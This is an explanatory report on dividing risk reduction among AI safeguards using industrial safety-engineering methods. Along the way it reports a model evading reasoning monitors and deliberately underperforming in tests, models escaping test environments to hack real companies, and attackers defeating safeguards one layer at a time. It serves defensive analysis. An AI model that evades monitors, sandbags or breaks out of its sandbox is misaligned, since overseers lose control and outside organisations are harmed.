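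If the measures miss any of the conditions, engineers can still treat them as independent after an analysis that shows they are *sufficiently independent*. This means that the probability of a dependent failure is sufficiently low compared with the overall safety integrity requirements. IEC doesn't say how low that is. Suppose the engineers decide that shared causes may use up a tenth of the failures they can accept. Refusals and the filter may together fail against 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of attempts, so a shared cause may defeat both in at most 0.0005, or one attempt in 2,000. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, they would need about

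$$\frac{3}{0.0005} = 6{,}000$$

complete attack campaigns without a single double failure from a shared cause. They would also see about 30 double failures by coincidence, and would have to tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic's test of its newest filters amounted to roughly 58 campaigns. A developer therefore has to argue for sufficient independence mainly from how the measures work.

Plant engineers often put a number on shared causes with a *beta factor*, the share of a measure's failures that also disable the similar measures beside it. In an annex to part 6 of the standard, IEC (1997) provides tables for estimating it. Take two filters that each miss 0.05 of harmful requests, with an illustrative beta factor of 10%. Both miss the same request with a probability of about

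$$0.1 \times 0.05 + (0.9 \times 0.05)^2 \approx 0.007$$

which is nearly three times the 0.0025 that independence would give. A third filter of the same kind almost eliminates the second term but leaves the first, so no number of such filters can bring the figure below 0.005. IEC's tables are for electronic safety systems, and an AI developer would have to find its own value.

### AI safeguards against the conditions

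In a typical hosted service, most pairs of safeguards fail several of the conditions.

| Condition | Refusals and output filter | Output filter and account suspension | Either of these and DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different approaches | No, both judge whether a text is harmful | Partly, since suspension considers behaviour over time | Yes, suppliers check the order and the customer |
| Different technologies | Usually not, both are neural networks | Partly, if people review the accounts | Yes, while screening mainly compares sequences |
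| No shared parts or services | No, if the filter reads the model's internal activity or comes from the same base model | No, if reviews start from the filter's flags | Yes |
| No shared procedures | No, one company tests and updates both | No | Mostly, since different companies run them |
| Physical separation | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

Only DNA screening comes close to meeting all five, and even it isn't fully separate from the AI safeguards. An attacker who gets past those safeguards may use the model to redesign a dangerous protein so that screening software is less likely to recognise it. A failure of the AI safeguards therefore makes a screening failure more likely.

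Physical distance between safeguards gives little protection against a jailbreak, because the jailbreak reaches every safeguard as text. For AI, a more useful version of the last condition would be that nobody can disable two safeguards by taking over one computer or account. A monitor running on a machine that the agent administers would not meet this condition.

Filters often share an origin with the model they protect. A developer may build its filter from a smaller version of the same model, or use one model to write the examples that train both the model's refusals and the filter. If those examples leave out a certain way of disguising a harmful request, neither the model nor the filter learns to recognise it. Buying the filter from another company helps less than one might expect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research showing that language models that shared more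 errors were worse at overseeing one another, and that models from different vendors agreed most of the time when both were wrong.

Failures can be linked in conventional software too. Safety engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams from one specification would have independent faults, but Knight and Leveson tested this assumption and found that it was false. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so the teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

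### Several training methods in one model

A developer might instead hope to get independent protection by training the same model in several ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection depends on whether the methods fail independently. If ten methods each fail with a probability of 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, the same as for a single method.

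They compared seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current models: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In the analysis, all three may fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
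- The model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process that all three methods share. They found it more promising to combine AI debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, with representation engineering, in which researchers change the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and nobody knows yet whether they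 work well together.

Dung and Mai base the comparison on their own judgement and call it exploratory. They identify conditions in which methods might fail together but give no probabilities, so a developer can't calculate a beta factor from the comparison. In an allocation, all the training methods should therefore share one entry, with a failure fraction that testers measure on the finished model. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and governance controls, but consider them promising additions because these controls differ so much from training.

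### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI relies mainly on training to prevent GPT-6 Astra from causing harm that nobody requested, and uses monitoring as an additional layer. The two layers are linked because the monitors read text that the trained model writes. A model that has learned to hide its intentions could defeat both.

OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks, and it remained undetected in adversarial tests in which it deliberately did badly in evaluations. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that it can evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so on its own.

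In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, there could also be fewer flags because Astra's reasoning revealed less. A developer that counts the drop in flags as evidence that its training worked should therefore check a sample of the actions without using the model's reasoning.

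Better training can also make an unchanged monitor less effective. Suppose that agents commit 100 violations, 90 careless and 10 concealed, and that the monitor misses 5% of the careless ones and 80% of the concealed ones. The developer then retrains the model, eliminating nine in ten of the careless violations but none of the concealed ones.

| | Careless | Concealed | Missed by the monitor | Monitor's failure fraction |
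|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 90 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| After the new training | 9 | 10 | 8.45 | 0.44 |

The new training reduces violations by a factor of 5.3, and the monitor originally reduced them by a factor of 8. Multiplying these factors predicts that about 2.4 violations will get through, but more than three times as many do. The numbers are illustrative, but the effect is general, because one measure removes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones for the next.

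Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that competitors might adopt and extend this technique until people can no longer read any of their models' reasoning. Monitoring would then become less effective at several companies for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

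### One tester for four developers

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests by the same company, Irregular. Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of the few specialised providers of such tests, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. These incidents were separate from the intrusion into Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

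Meta blamed the tester for a misconfiguration that let Meta's model connect to the internet, and Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Attack of the Fanboy, *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*). Google's model entered the systems of three companies in May. It cracked a password to get into one and used login details it found in public repositories to get into the other two (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' disclosures concerned one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). It had told the developers about it in late July. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’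 testing* puts the Meta and Anthropic cases in July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to a single test scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. They gave the model this name and the internal addresses of the simulated target, and internet access was on by mistake. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model attacked the real domain. Irregular's chief executive later said that staff hadn't configured the isolation controls for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

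The faulty setup weakened three measures at once. Network isolation was missing. The model's own restraint was less useful because the model treated the targets as simulated, although Google says its model stopped each time it recognised that it had entered a real service. Monitoring was difficult because the test required attacks, so nearly everything in the logs looked suspicious. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. An allocation that multiplied separate factors for isolation, restraint and monitoring would have greatly overstated the protection in this scenario.

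Irregular argues that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause doesn't make them a single incident. An allocation needs Woodward's distinction because each organisation that a model broke into suffered its own hazardous event, and the shared cause explains why there were several. Constantin is right that one bad test environment is weaker evidence of dangerous models than four unrelated escapes would be, but it is stronger evidence that the four companies' protections were not independent.

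A shared tester can also cause the same error in several allocations. If it overlooks one kind of attack, every developer that uses the tester's results will give its own safeguards too much credit against that attack. IEC's condition on shared test procedures suggests using a second tester with different methods, at least for the largest credits. This could be expensive and slow because so few specialised companies are available.

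### An attacker who tries every layer

IEC's conditions cover equipment failures and human mistakes. The scope of the 1997 text excludes precautions against unauthorised people interfering with the safety functions. An attacker is a shared cause of failure that separating the safeguards cannot remove, because the same attacker faces all of them and can look for what they have in common.

An attacker can also defeat the safeguards one at a time. Suppose it takes 100 tries on average to find wording that gets past the refusals, and another 100 to get past the filter. An attacker who tries random prompts until one beats both needs about 10,000 tries. One who can tell which safeguard blocked a request can keep the wording that works on the refusals and vary the rest. That takes about 200 tries, because the effort for each safeguard is added instead of multiplied. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*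 (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that McKenzie and colleagues defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. An operator can make this harder by giving the same response whichever safeguard blocks a request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people confuse three measurements. The first is whether the same harmful tasks get past each safeguard when testers write a separate prompt for each safeguard. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The third is the result of attacking the complete system. Only the third measures what an operator faces, and the other two don't reliably predict it.

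They made all three measurements with seven safeguards, including a separate classifier, a filter for unusual text and two probes of the model's internal activity. The attackers knew which defence they faced. The two protected models were small open ones from 2023, so the exact rates have little bearing on current services, but several findings concern the method of measurement:

- The complete system let through more attacks than multiplication predicted, in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also refused more harmless requests than predicted.
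- No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack agreed with each other when there was no safeguard at all. Much of the link came from some harmful tasks being easier to obtain than others.
- The classifier stopped nearly every attack of one kind but let through about a fifth of another kind, even though the second attacker made far fewer attempts.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a similar measurement, in which failures correlated at 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen measurable pairs of safeguards. Here too the link almost disappeared among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the safeguards don't necessarily share a technical flaw, which matters to an engineer trying to repair them. Multiplying their failure rates is still not justified, because several safeguards are weak at once when an attacker asks for something easy to obtain.

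### The allocation with a linked filter

Alotaibi and Ahmed use an exact formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same input. Let $a$ and $b$ be their failure fractions and $r$ the correlation between their failures. Then

$$\text{joint failure fraction} = ab + r\,\sigma_a\,\sigma_b, \qquad \sigma_a = \sqrt{a(1-a)}, \quad \sigma_b = \sqrt{b(1-b)}$$

The two standard deviations, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, depend only on the failure fractions. If $r$ is zero, only the product $ab$ remains. The table applies the formula to refusals and the filter in the allocation, and holds account suspension at 0.2 and DNA screening at 0.1.

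| Correlation | Attempts that beat both refusals and filter | Share of what passes refusals that the filter misses | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 12% | 0.023 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 25% | 0.049 |
| 0.69 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.1 |

In the last row the filter misses half of what passes the refusals, and the result is ten times the target. This is the worst case for these two failure fractions, because all five attempts that the filter misses are among the ten that got past the refusals. Testers who ran the filter alone on all 100 attempts would still measure a failure fraction of 0.05, so an operator can't discover the problem from separate tests, however accurate they are.

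The operator can avoid assuming independence by measuring each safeguard only on the attempts that got past the earlier ones. Multiplying the fractions that get past each safeguard is then valid even if the safeguards' failures are linked. This is easy enough for refusals and filters, since testers can attack both together, as Anthropic's testers did. It is much harder for the whole chain, because the developer and the DNA suppliers would have to run a joint test.

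Without a joint test, the later fractions are probably too optimistic. Groups that get past both refusals and the filter are likely to be more skilled than average, and may also be better at opening new accounts and choosing suppliers. The next table shows this case and two possible fixes.

| Case | Refusals | Filter, on what remains | Suspension | Screening | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
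| Independent failures | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Linked filter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linked filter, and later measures fail twice as often | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Linked filter, with much better account suspension | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weaker but independent filter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The filter in the last row misses twice as many harmful requests as the original when tested alone, but it allows only a fifth as many successes as the linked filter. A developer that compared only individual test scores would choose the wrong filter. Dung and Mai similarly argue that, when setting research priorities, a method that fails more often can be worth more if it fails under different conditions. The weaker filter still allows twice the tolerable number of successes, so the developer would also have to strengthen another measure.

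### The same allocation for open weights

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. A capable group can train the refusals away, so their failure fraction rises to 1. It can run the model on its own computers, without the filter or an account that anybody could suspend. Only DNA screening remains:

$$100 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 10 \text{ successes a year}$$

The developer has to reduce this figure by a further factor of 1,000 to meet the target. The real figure could be higher, because some groups that a hosted service would have discouraged may now try.

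Changes to the model can supply only part of it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that retraining on a small dataset may reverse unlearning. The factor of 2.5 from data filtering in the earlier biological example is harder to undo, but it would still leave a factor of 400. IEC's clause doesn't provide for a weaker target, so the developer has to change the architecture, which it can do in several ways.

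| Choice | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Remove the ability during training | A factor of 1,000 that survives retraining and supplied documents |
| Wait for better DNA screening | A failure fraction of 0.0001 instead of 0.1 |
| Combine data filtering (2.5) with screening that is ten times better | Another factor of 40 from somewhere else |
| Publish a less capable model | Evidence that it gives these groups almost no help, even after retraining |
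| Give the weights only to vetted organisations | Almost no leaks, since one leaked copy can reach everybody |
| Offer the model only as a hosted service | The allocation above, with its linked failures |
| Don't release the model | Secure storage of the weights |

The combination in the third row would still allow 0.4 successes a year. For this hazardous event and with these numbers, the developer's remaining options are therefore a less capable model, restricted access or no release. The conclusion could differ for an event that the model hardly affects or that outside defences handle well.

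Publishing the weights also prevents later corrections. The developer receives no logs like those plant owners use to check an allocation, and can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Its allocation therefore has to account for the retraining methods attackers may have in a few years, as well as those they have today.

Open weights have benefits that the calculation leaves out. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals can use it without sending patients' data to another company, and defenders can use it without asking permission. These benefits could justify a higher tolerable risk. But whoever sets the tolerable risk should weigh them before the allocation, because a developer that raises the tolerable risk after exceeding it can justify any release.

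### The argument from marginal risk

A developer may object that ten successes a year is the wrong figure to consider. If attackers can already get the same help from another open-weight model, they will succeed about ten times a year whatever this developer does. Releasing its model would add almost nothing to that number, and withholding it would only deprive legitimate users.

The argument is strong because, without some comparison, a developer would have to answer for attacks that people could have carried out with a textbook. If the existing model gives the same help with the same hazardous event, the marginal risk is close to zero and the release meets a target for added attacks. But the two models have to be very similar. If the older one leads to 9.5 successes a year and the new one to 10, the difference looks small on most benchmarks, yet the extra 0.5 is still 50 times the target.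 The developer would have to measure both models after retraining, with testers of the same skill, and probably no one could detect such a small difference.

The first developer to publish a dangerous capability can't claim that its marginal risk is near zero, because its release raises the total from about 0.01 successes a year to 10. Developers who publish the same capability later can show that theirs is, so a regulator that tests only marginal risk would approve every release after the first. Comparing every release with the situation before the first one avoids this problem, but it makes later developers responsible for a risk they can't reverse.

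The existence of an equally capable open model also reduces the credit that a hosted service can claim. Suppose the hosted safeguards still stop all but 0.1 of the 100 attempts before DNA screening, as they would with independent failures. If the other 99.9 groups switch to the open model, the number of successes is

$$(0.1 + 99.9) \times 0.1 = 10$$

The hosted safeguards work as before, but they no longer reduce the number of attacks. An operator could still meet a target for attacks its own service enables, but meeting a target for all attacks would require a further 1,000-fold reduction from measures that work whichever model the attacker uses.

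## Who should carry out the allocation

No single company controls all the measures in the biological example. Somebody has to divide the risk reduction among the developer, the operator and the DNA suppliers, and check that their combined reductions meet the target. In a chemical plant, the owner does this. Several parties could do it for a general-purpose AI model, but each lacks something the job requires.

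### What an allocator needs

Whoever allocates the safety requirements has to have information about every layer. In the earlier example where two companies counted the same filter twice, either company could have found the mistake in the other's test records, but neither had access to the other's records.

The allocator also needs authority to impose requirements. If joint tests show that the output filter misses half of the harmful responses that the model fails to refuse, the allocator must be able to order a better filter or stop the release.

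Whoever allocates the requirements needs expertise well beyond machine learning. For instance, deciding how much DNA screening should count toward a safety requirement takes knowledge of how suppliers investigate suspicious orders, and a company that trains language models may have no employees with that knowledge.

Finally, the allocator should be liable for errors. An allocator who loses nothing by being wrong has little reason to look for evidence that a filter reduces risk by a factor of 10 rather than 100. The owner of a pressure vessel, by comparison, pays for damage and injuries if the relief valve performs worse than assumed.

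Ziosi and colleagues identify the parties best placed to work on each open problem in frontier AI risk management. The table compares five of these parties as possible allocators.

| | Sight of every layer | Authority to impose requirements | Competence | Liability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, plus filters and accounts if it hosts the service | Over its own staff, and over deployers by contract | Best on the model, weaker on outside defences | Limited by what courts award and what it can pay |
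| Deployer | Its own users, tools and product | Over its own product | Knows the use, often knows little about AI safety | For harm from its product |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, from many companies | By law, within its territory | Often short of specialists | Political, rarely financial |
| Standards body | No particular product | None, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Can draw on many companies' experts | Almost none |
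| Independent assessor | Whatever the client discloses | None, though it can refuse approval | Specialised, but few such companies exist | Mainly its reputation |

A developer sees less of how its model is used if it sells the model through other companies. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service where model developers can't see the traffic. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see how most people use the model.

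The same essay makes the case for deployers. It argues that safety is a relationship between a system and its surroundings, so a developer can't finish the safety work before release. A hospital knows which patients an AI system will help to triage, and a bank knows which database its agent can change. But the essay also cites a survey in which 70% of banking firms used AI agents in some capacity and fewer than 12% described their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. Most deployers would therefore need a good deal of help to check an allocation for their own product.

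### How other industries divide the work

In the process industry, the plant owner carries out the allocation under IEC 61511. The owner meets all four requirements reasonably well. It can inspect the vessel, the valve and the shutdown system, order changes to any of them, hire engineers for the analysis, and expect to pay for an accident. It also has to operate the plant under that allocation, for a period Lundteigen puts at 10 to 30 years or more.

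An owner doesn't decide everything alone. Regulations and industry practice can require a particular measure regardless of the calculation, so Lundteigen describes the approach as risk-informed rather than purely risk-based. Independent certification companies, such as members of the TÜV group in Germany, assess components before the owner buys them.

The maker of a component usually doesn't know which plant it will be used in. The 2010 edition of the IEC standard deals with this through the *compliant item*, a component for which the supplier claims conformity with parts of the standard. The supplier must provide a *safety manual* that specifies what the component does, how it can fail, how often it fails and under what conditions these figures hold. The engineers who build the component into a safety system must keep to those conditions.

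Suppose that a pressure sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours, and that only a test reveals it. A fault that appears at a random time between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

$$\text{failure fraction} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of hidden faults and $T$ the time between tests. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the failure fraction is about 0.0044. If the owner tests only every four years, it rises to 0.0175. The first figure is in the band for SIL 2 and the second in the band for SIL 1, although the sensor is the same. These numbers are illustrative. A safety manual that gave the failure fraction without the test interval would be nearly useless.

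The car industry's standard ISO 26262 has a similar arrangement, called a *safety element out of context*. A supplier that develops a brake controller for no particular car has to assume what the car will require of the controller and what the rest of the car will do. It might assume that another system takes over within 100 milliseconds if the controller fails. A carmaker that buys the controller must check that this assumption holds for its car. If the takeover takes 300 milliseconds, the car or the controller has to change. When the supplier knows its customer, the two sign a *development interface agreement* that specifies who carries out each safety activity.

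In nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides protection into five levels.

| Level | Purpose | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Designer and operator |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Operator |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the design anticipates | Operator, using built-in safety systems |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident and keep the release small | Operator |
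| 5 | Protect people outside the plant after a release | Mainly public authorities |

The fifth level includes evacuation and food restrictions, which power companies can't order, so an operator that relies on it needs the authorities to cooperate. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, New York, concluded that people couldn't safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The finished plant never entered commercial service, and its owner agreed in 1989 to close it.

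The US nuclear regulator changed its rules so that a utility could submit its own emergency plan if local government refused to help. The regulator assumed that officials would do their best in a real emergency. A developer makes much the same assumption if it counts DNA screening or outbreak response toward its safety requirements without any agreement with the people who provide them.

### A safety manual for a general-purpose model

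Like the sensor maker, the developer of a general-purpose model sells a component without knowing where customers will use it. In a safety manual, the developer could tell deployers which protection they can rely on and under what conditions. Model cards and system cards, which describe intended uses and limitations, are a start, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers adopt such documentation unevenly.

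| Entry in the manual | Pressure sensor | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Reports pressure over a stated range | Refuses help with named hazardous events |
| Configuration | Hardware and software version | Model version, system prompt and filters in use |
| Failures | Hidden dangerous faults per hour | Share of attack campaigns that succeed, for testers with stated skills and time |
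| Limits of use | Temperature and vibration | Permitted tools, network access and further training |
| Upkeep | Test every 12 months | Repeat the measurement for each new version and after each published jailbreak |
| Duties of the buyer | Correct installation | Monitoring, response times and reports of incidents |

A coding agent shows what a deployer could do with it. The numbers are illustrative. The manual states that with the developer's system prompt and software, the agent tries to attack an outside system on one opportunity in 1,000. With a short prompt of the deployer's own, it tries on one in 20. The deployer's network isolation fails against one attempt in 50, independently of the prompt, and its target is one successful attack per 20,000 opportunities. With the developer's prompt the rate is

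$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

which meets the target. With its own prompt the rate is one in 1,000, and the deployer misses the target by a factor of 20. It would then need isolation that fails on no more than one attempt in 1,000. Without the second figure in the manual, the deployer would have no reason to think that rewriting a prompt affects how good its isolation must be.

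The first difficulty is that a sensor fails in a few known ways, while developers keep discovering new ways for a model to fail, so a model's manual would be incomplete when published. The developer could still report what its tests covered and commit to notifying deployers of each new weakness, as software companies do for security flaws. The manual would then be useful for the hazardous events the developer has tested, but the deployer would have no number for any others.

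The manual also goes out of date with each new version of the model. A deployer that upgrades automatically may be relying on a manual for a model it no longer uses. The developer could keep the old version available until deployers have repeated their calculations, but if it released the new version to fix a safety problem, this could leave deployers exposed to that problem for longer.

A harder problem is that many buyers can't check the assumptions. A carmaker has engineers who can measure 100 milliseconds, but a small company that adds a chatbot to its website may have nobody who can tell whether its monitoring catches 95% of attacks. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* points to US banking guidance from 2011, which made banks responsible for errors in the models they used, even if another company had built them. The guidance required banks to have informed people challenge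 each model, with more scrutiny the more the bank relied on it. Small banks could do less of this work but couldn't skip it. Similarly, a developer could offer small deployers one fixed configuration in which the developer runs the monitoring, and require evidence only from deployers that want to change it.

The need for secrecy also limits what the manual can include. A list of known weaknesses would help attackers, and a developer with thousands of deployers can't expect all of them to keep it confidential. The developer can publish failure fractions and conditions of use without describing the attacks, but deployers then have to trust figures they can't reproduce, which makes outside checks more important.

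A manual could therefore work for hosted models, a short list of hazardous events and conditions that the deployer controls. For open-weight models, the manual is only advice, which an attacker can ignore.

### What laws and guidance assign

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it under its own authority. Article 26, as the same essay summarises it, requires deployers of high-risk systems to arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, make sure the input data are relevant and keep logs. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to score loan applications has therefore built a high-risk system, even if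 the model's developer never intended that use.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk as well. These duties are similar in form to providing the safety manual, but the Act doesn't require the developer to state a failure fraction or the downstream company to combine it with other figures.

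The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more specific about measures. Its list includes filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, staging access, and providing tools that help other parties reduce the risk. Signatories must choose measures that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining, and they must define risk tiers for each systemic risk. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories set the tiers themselves and don't have to assign each measure a numerical share of the protection.

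California's SB 53 likewise requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both the Californian and the European rules. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some internal uses.

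NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models, NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary. It deals mainly with what the original developer should do to anticipate, measure and manage misuse, though its second draft added practices for others in the supply chain. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, went further in its guidance for open models, which suggests measures for each of model providers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and application developers. This helps identify measures that nobody is responsible for, but it doesn't show whether the actors together do enough.

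OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments legally require developers, services that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This rule is simple and gives each duty to a party with the authority to carry it out. However, the combined safeguards could still be inadequate even if every party complied, as in the earlier example where a developer and a deployer each expected the other to monitor accounts.

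### Company policies as allocations

METR compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025. All twelve included measures to protect deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Most described the required protection in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's policy, for example, called for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release.

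METR singled out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Under xAI's August 2025 policy, a system could be deployed if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. In IEC 61508 terms, that is a failure fraction below 0.05, or a risk reduction factor of at least 20 compared with a system that answers everything. This is closer to an allocated amount than anything in the legal documents, but it covers the whole system and doesn't separate the effect of training from that of filters. A fixed list of queries also doesn't measure how often the system answers when people rephrase them.

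Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2026 separates what the company commits to doing by itself from what it asks of the whole industry. This is realistic because no developer has authority over its competitors. But nobody is responsible for a measure on the industry list until other companies or a government adopt it, so an allocation can't yet count it toward reducing risk. The policy doesn't state how much risk would remain if nobody adopted these measures.

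In September 2026 OpenAI called on developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which have three parts.

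In alignment training, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, remove faulty tasks from the training data and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Automatic graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, because the model could then learn to hide its intentions from monitors. For containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service the model can reach, using versions of the model from the same training run. They should also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. For monitoring, they should run a live system that catches a high share of misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically.

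These parts match the layers in an allocation well, and the guidelines address several failures from the Hugging Face intrusion. A high catch rate or a limit on test awareness could also become a target failure measure. But OpenAI doesn't start from a tolerable frequency or divide a total among the three parts. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would be a very large improvement on current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough.

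OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to deployment. During training, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections suffice for the model's capabilities and access. This allocation is qualitative. It identifies the layers and explains why reliance shifts between them, but it gives no numerical weights that an outsider could dispute.

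| Document | Who receives measures or duties | Amounts of risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | None |
| Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | None; developers define their own tiers |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Mainly developers | None |
| Partnership on AI | Several actors along the value chain | None |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic, with a separate list for the industry | No division among measures |
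| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Developers, during reinforcement learning | No division among measures |
| xAI's policy, 2025 | xAI | One failure fraction for the whole system |

### Should developers lead?

The best argument for leaving the allocation to developers is that they have most of the evidence. Only the operator of a hosted service can switch its filters off one at a time to measure what each one contributes, and the operator is often the developer. Developers are also the first to know when a new model behaves differently from the last one. A regulator that had to approve every filter change would delay fixes as well as releases.

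A developer can also enforce its decisions through technical controls. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every research job that runs agents needs an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, which it must include in every request for model output. If a monitor triggers a stop, the system refuses the job's further requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. No public authority could intervene that fast. Developers have also acted to their own disadvantage, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

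Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, takes the developer-led position furthest. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Knowing the safeguards doesn't qualify a developer to decide how much risk other people should bear. The developer also has a financial interest in a high tolerable frequency and generous credits. Liability only partly corrects this, because bankruptcy limits how much the developer can lose. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 1,000. It prevents an expected $100 million of damage a year, so it is worth its cost. But if the developer would lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected saving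 is only $10 million a year, and it wouldn't buy the safeguard if it considered only its own losses. The gap between the damage prevented and the developer's saving grows with the size of the disaster.

Some of developers' decisions suggest that they care about more than their own losses, but a careful developer still competes with less careful ones. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training and testing as a reason for common standards. A developer working alone also can't divide society's tolerable risk among all developers, however good its intentions.

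### Should public authorities lead?

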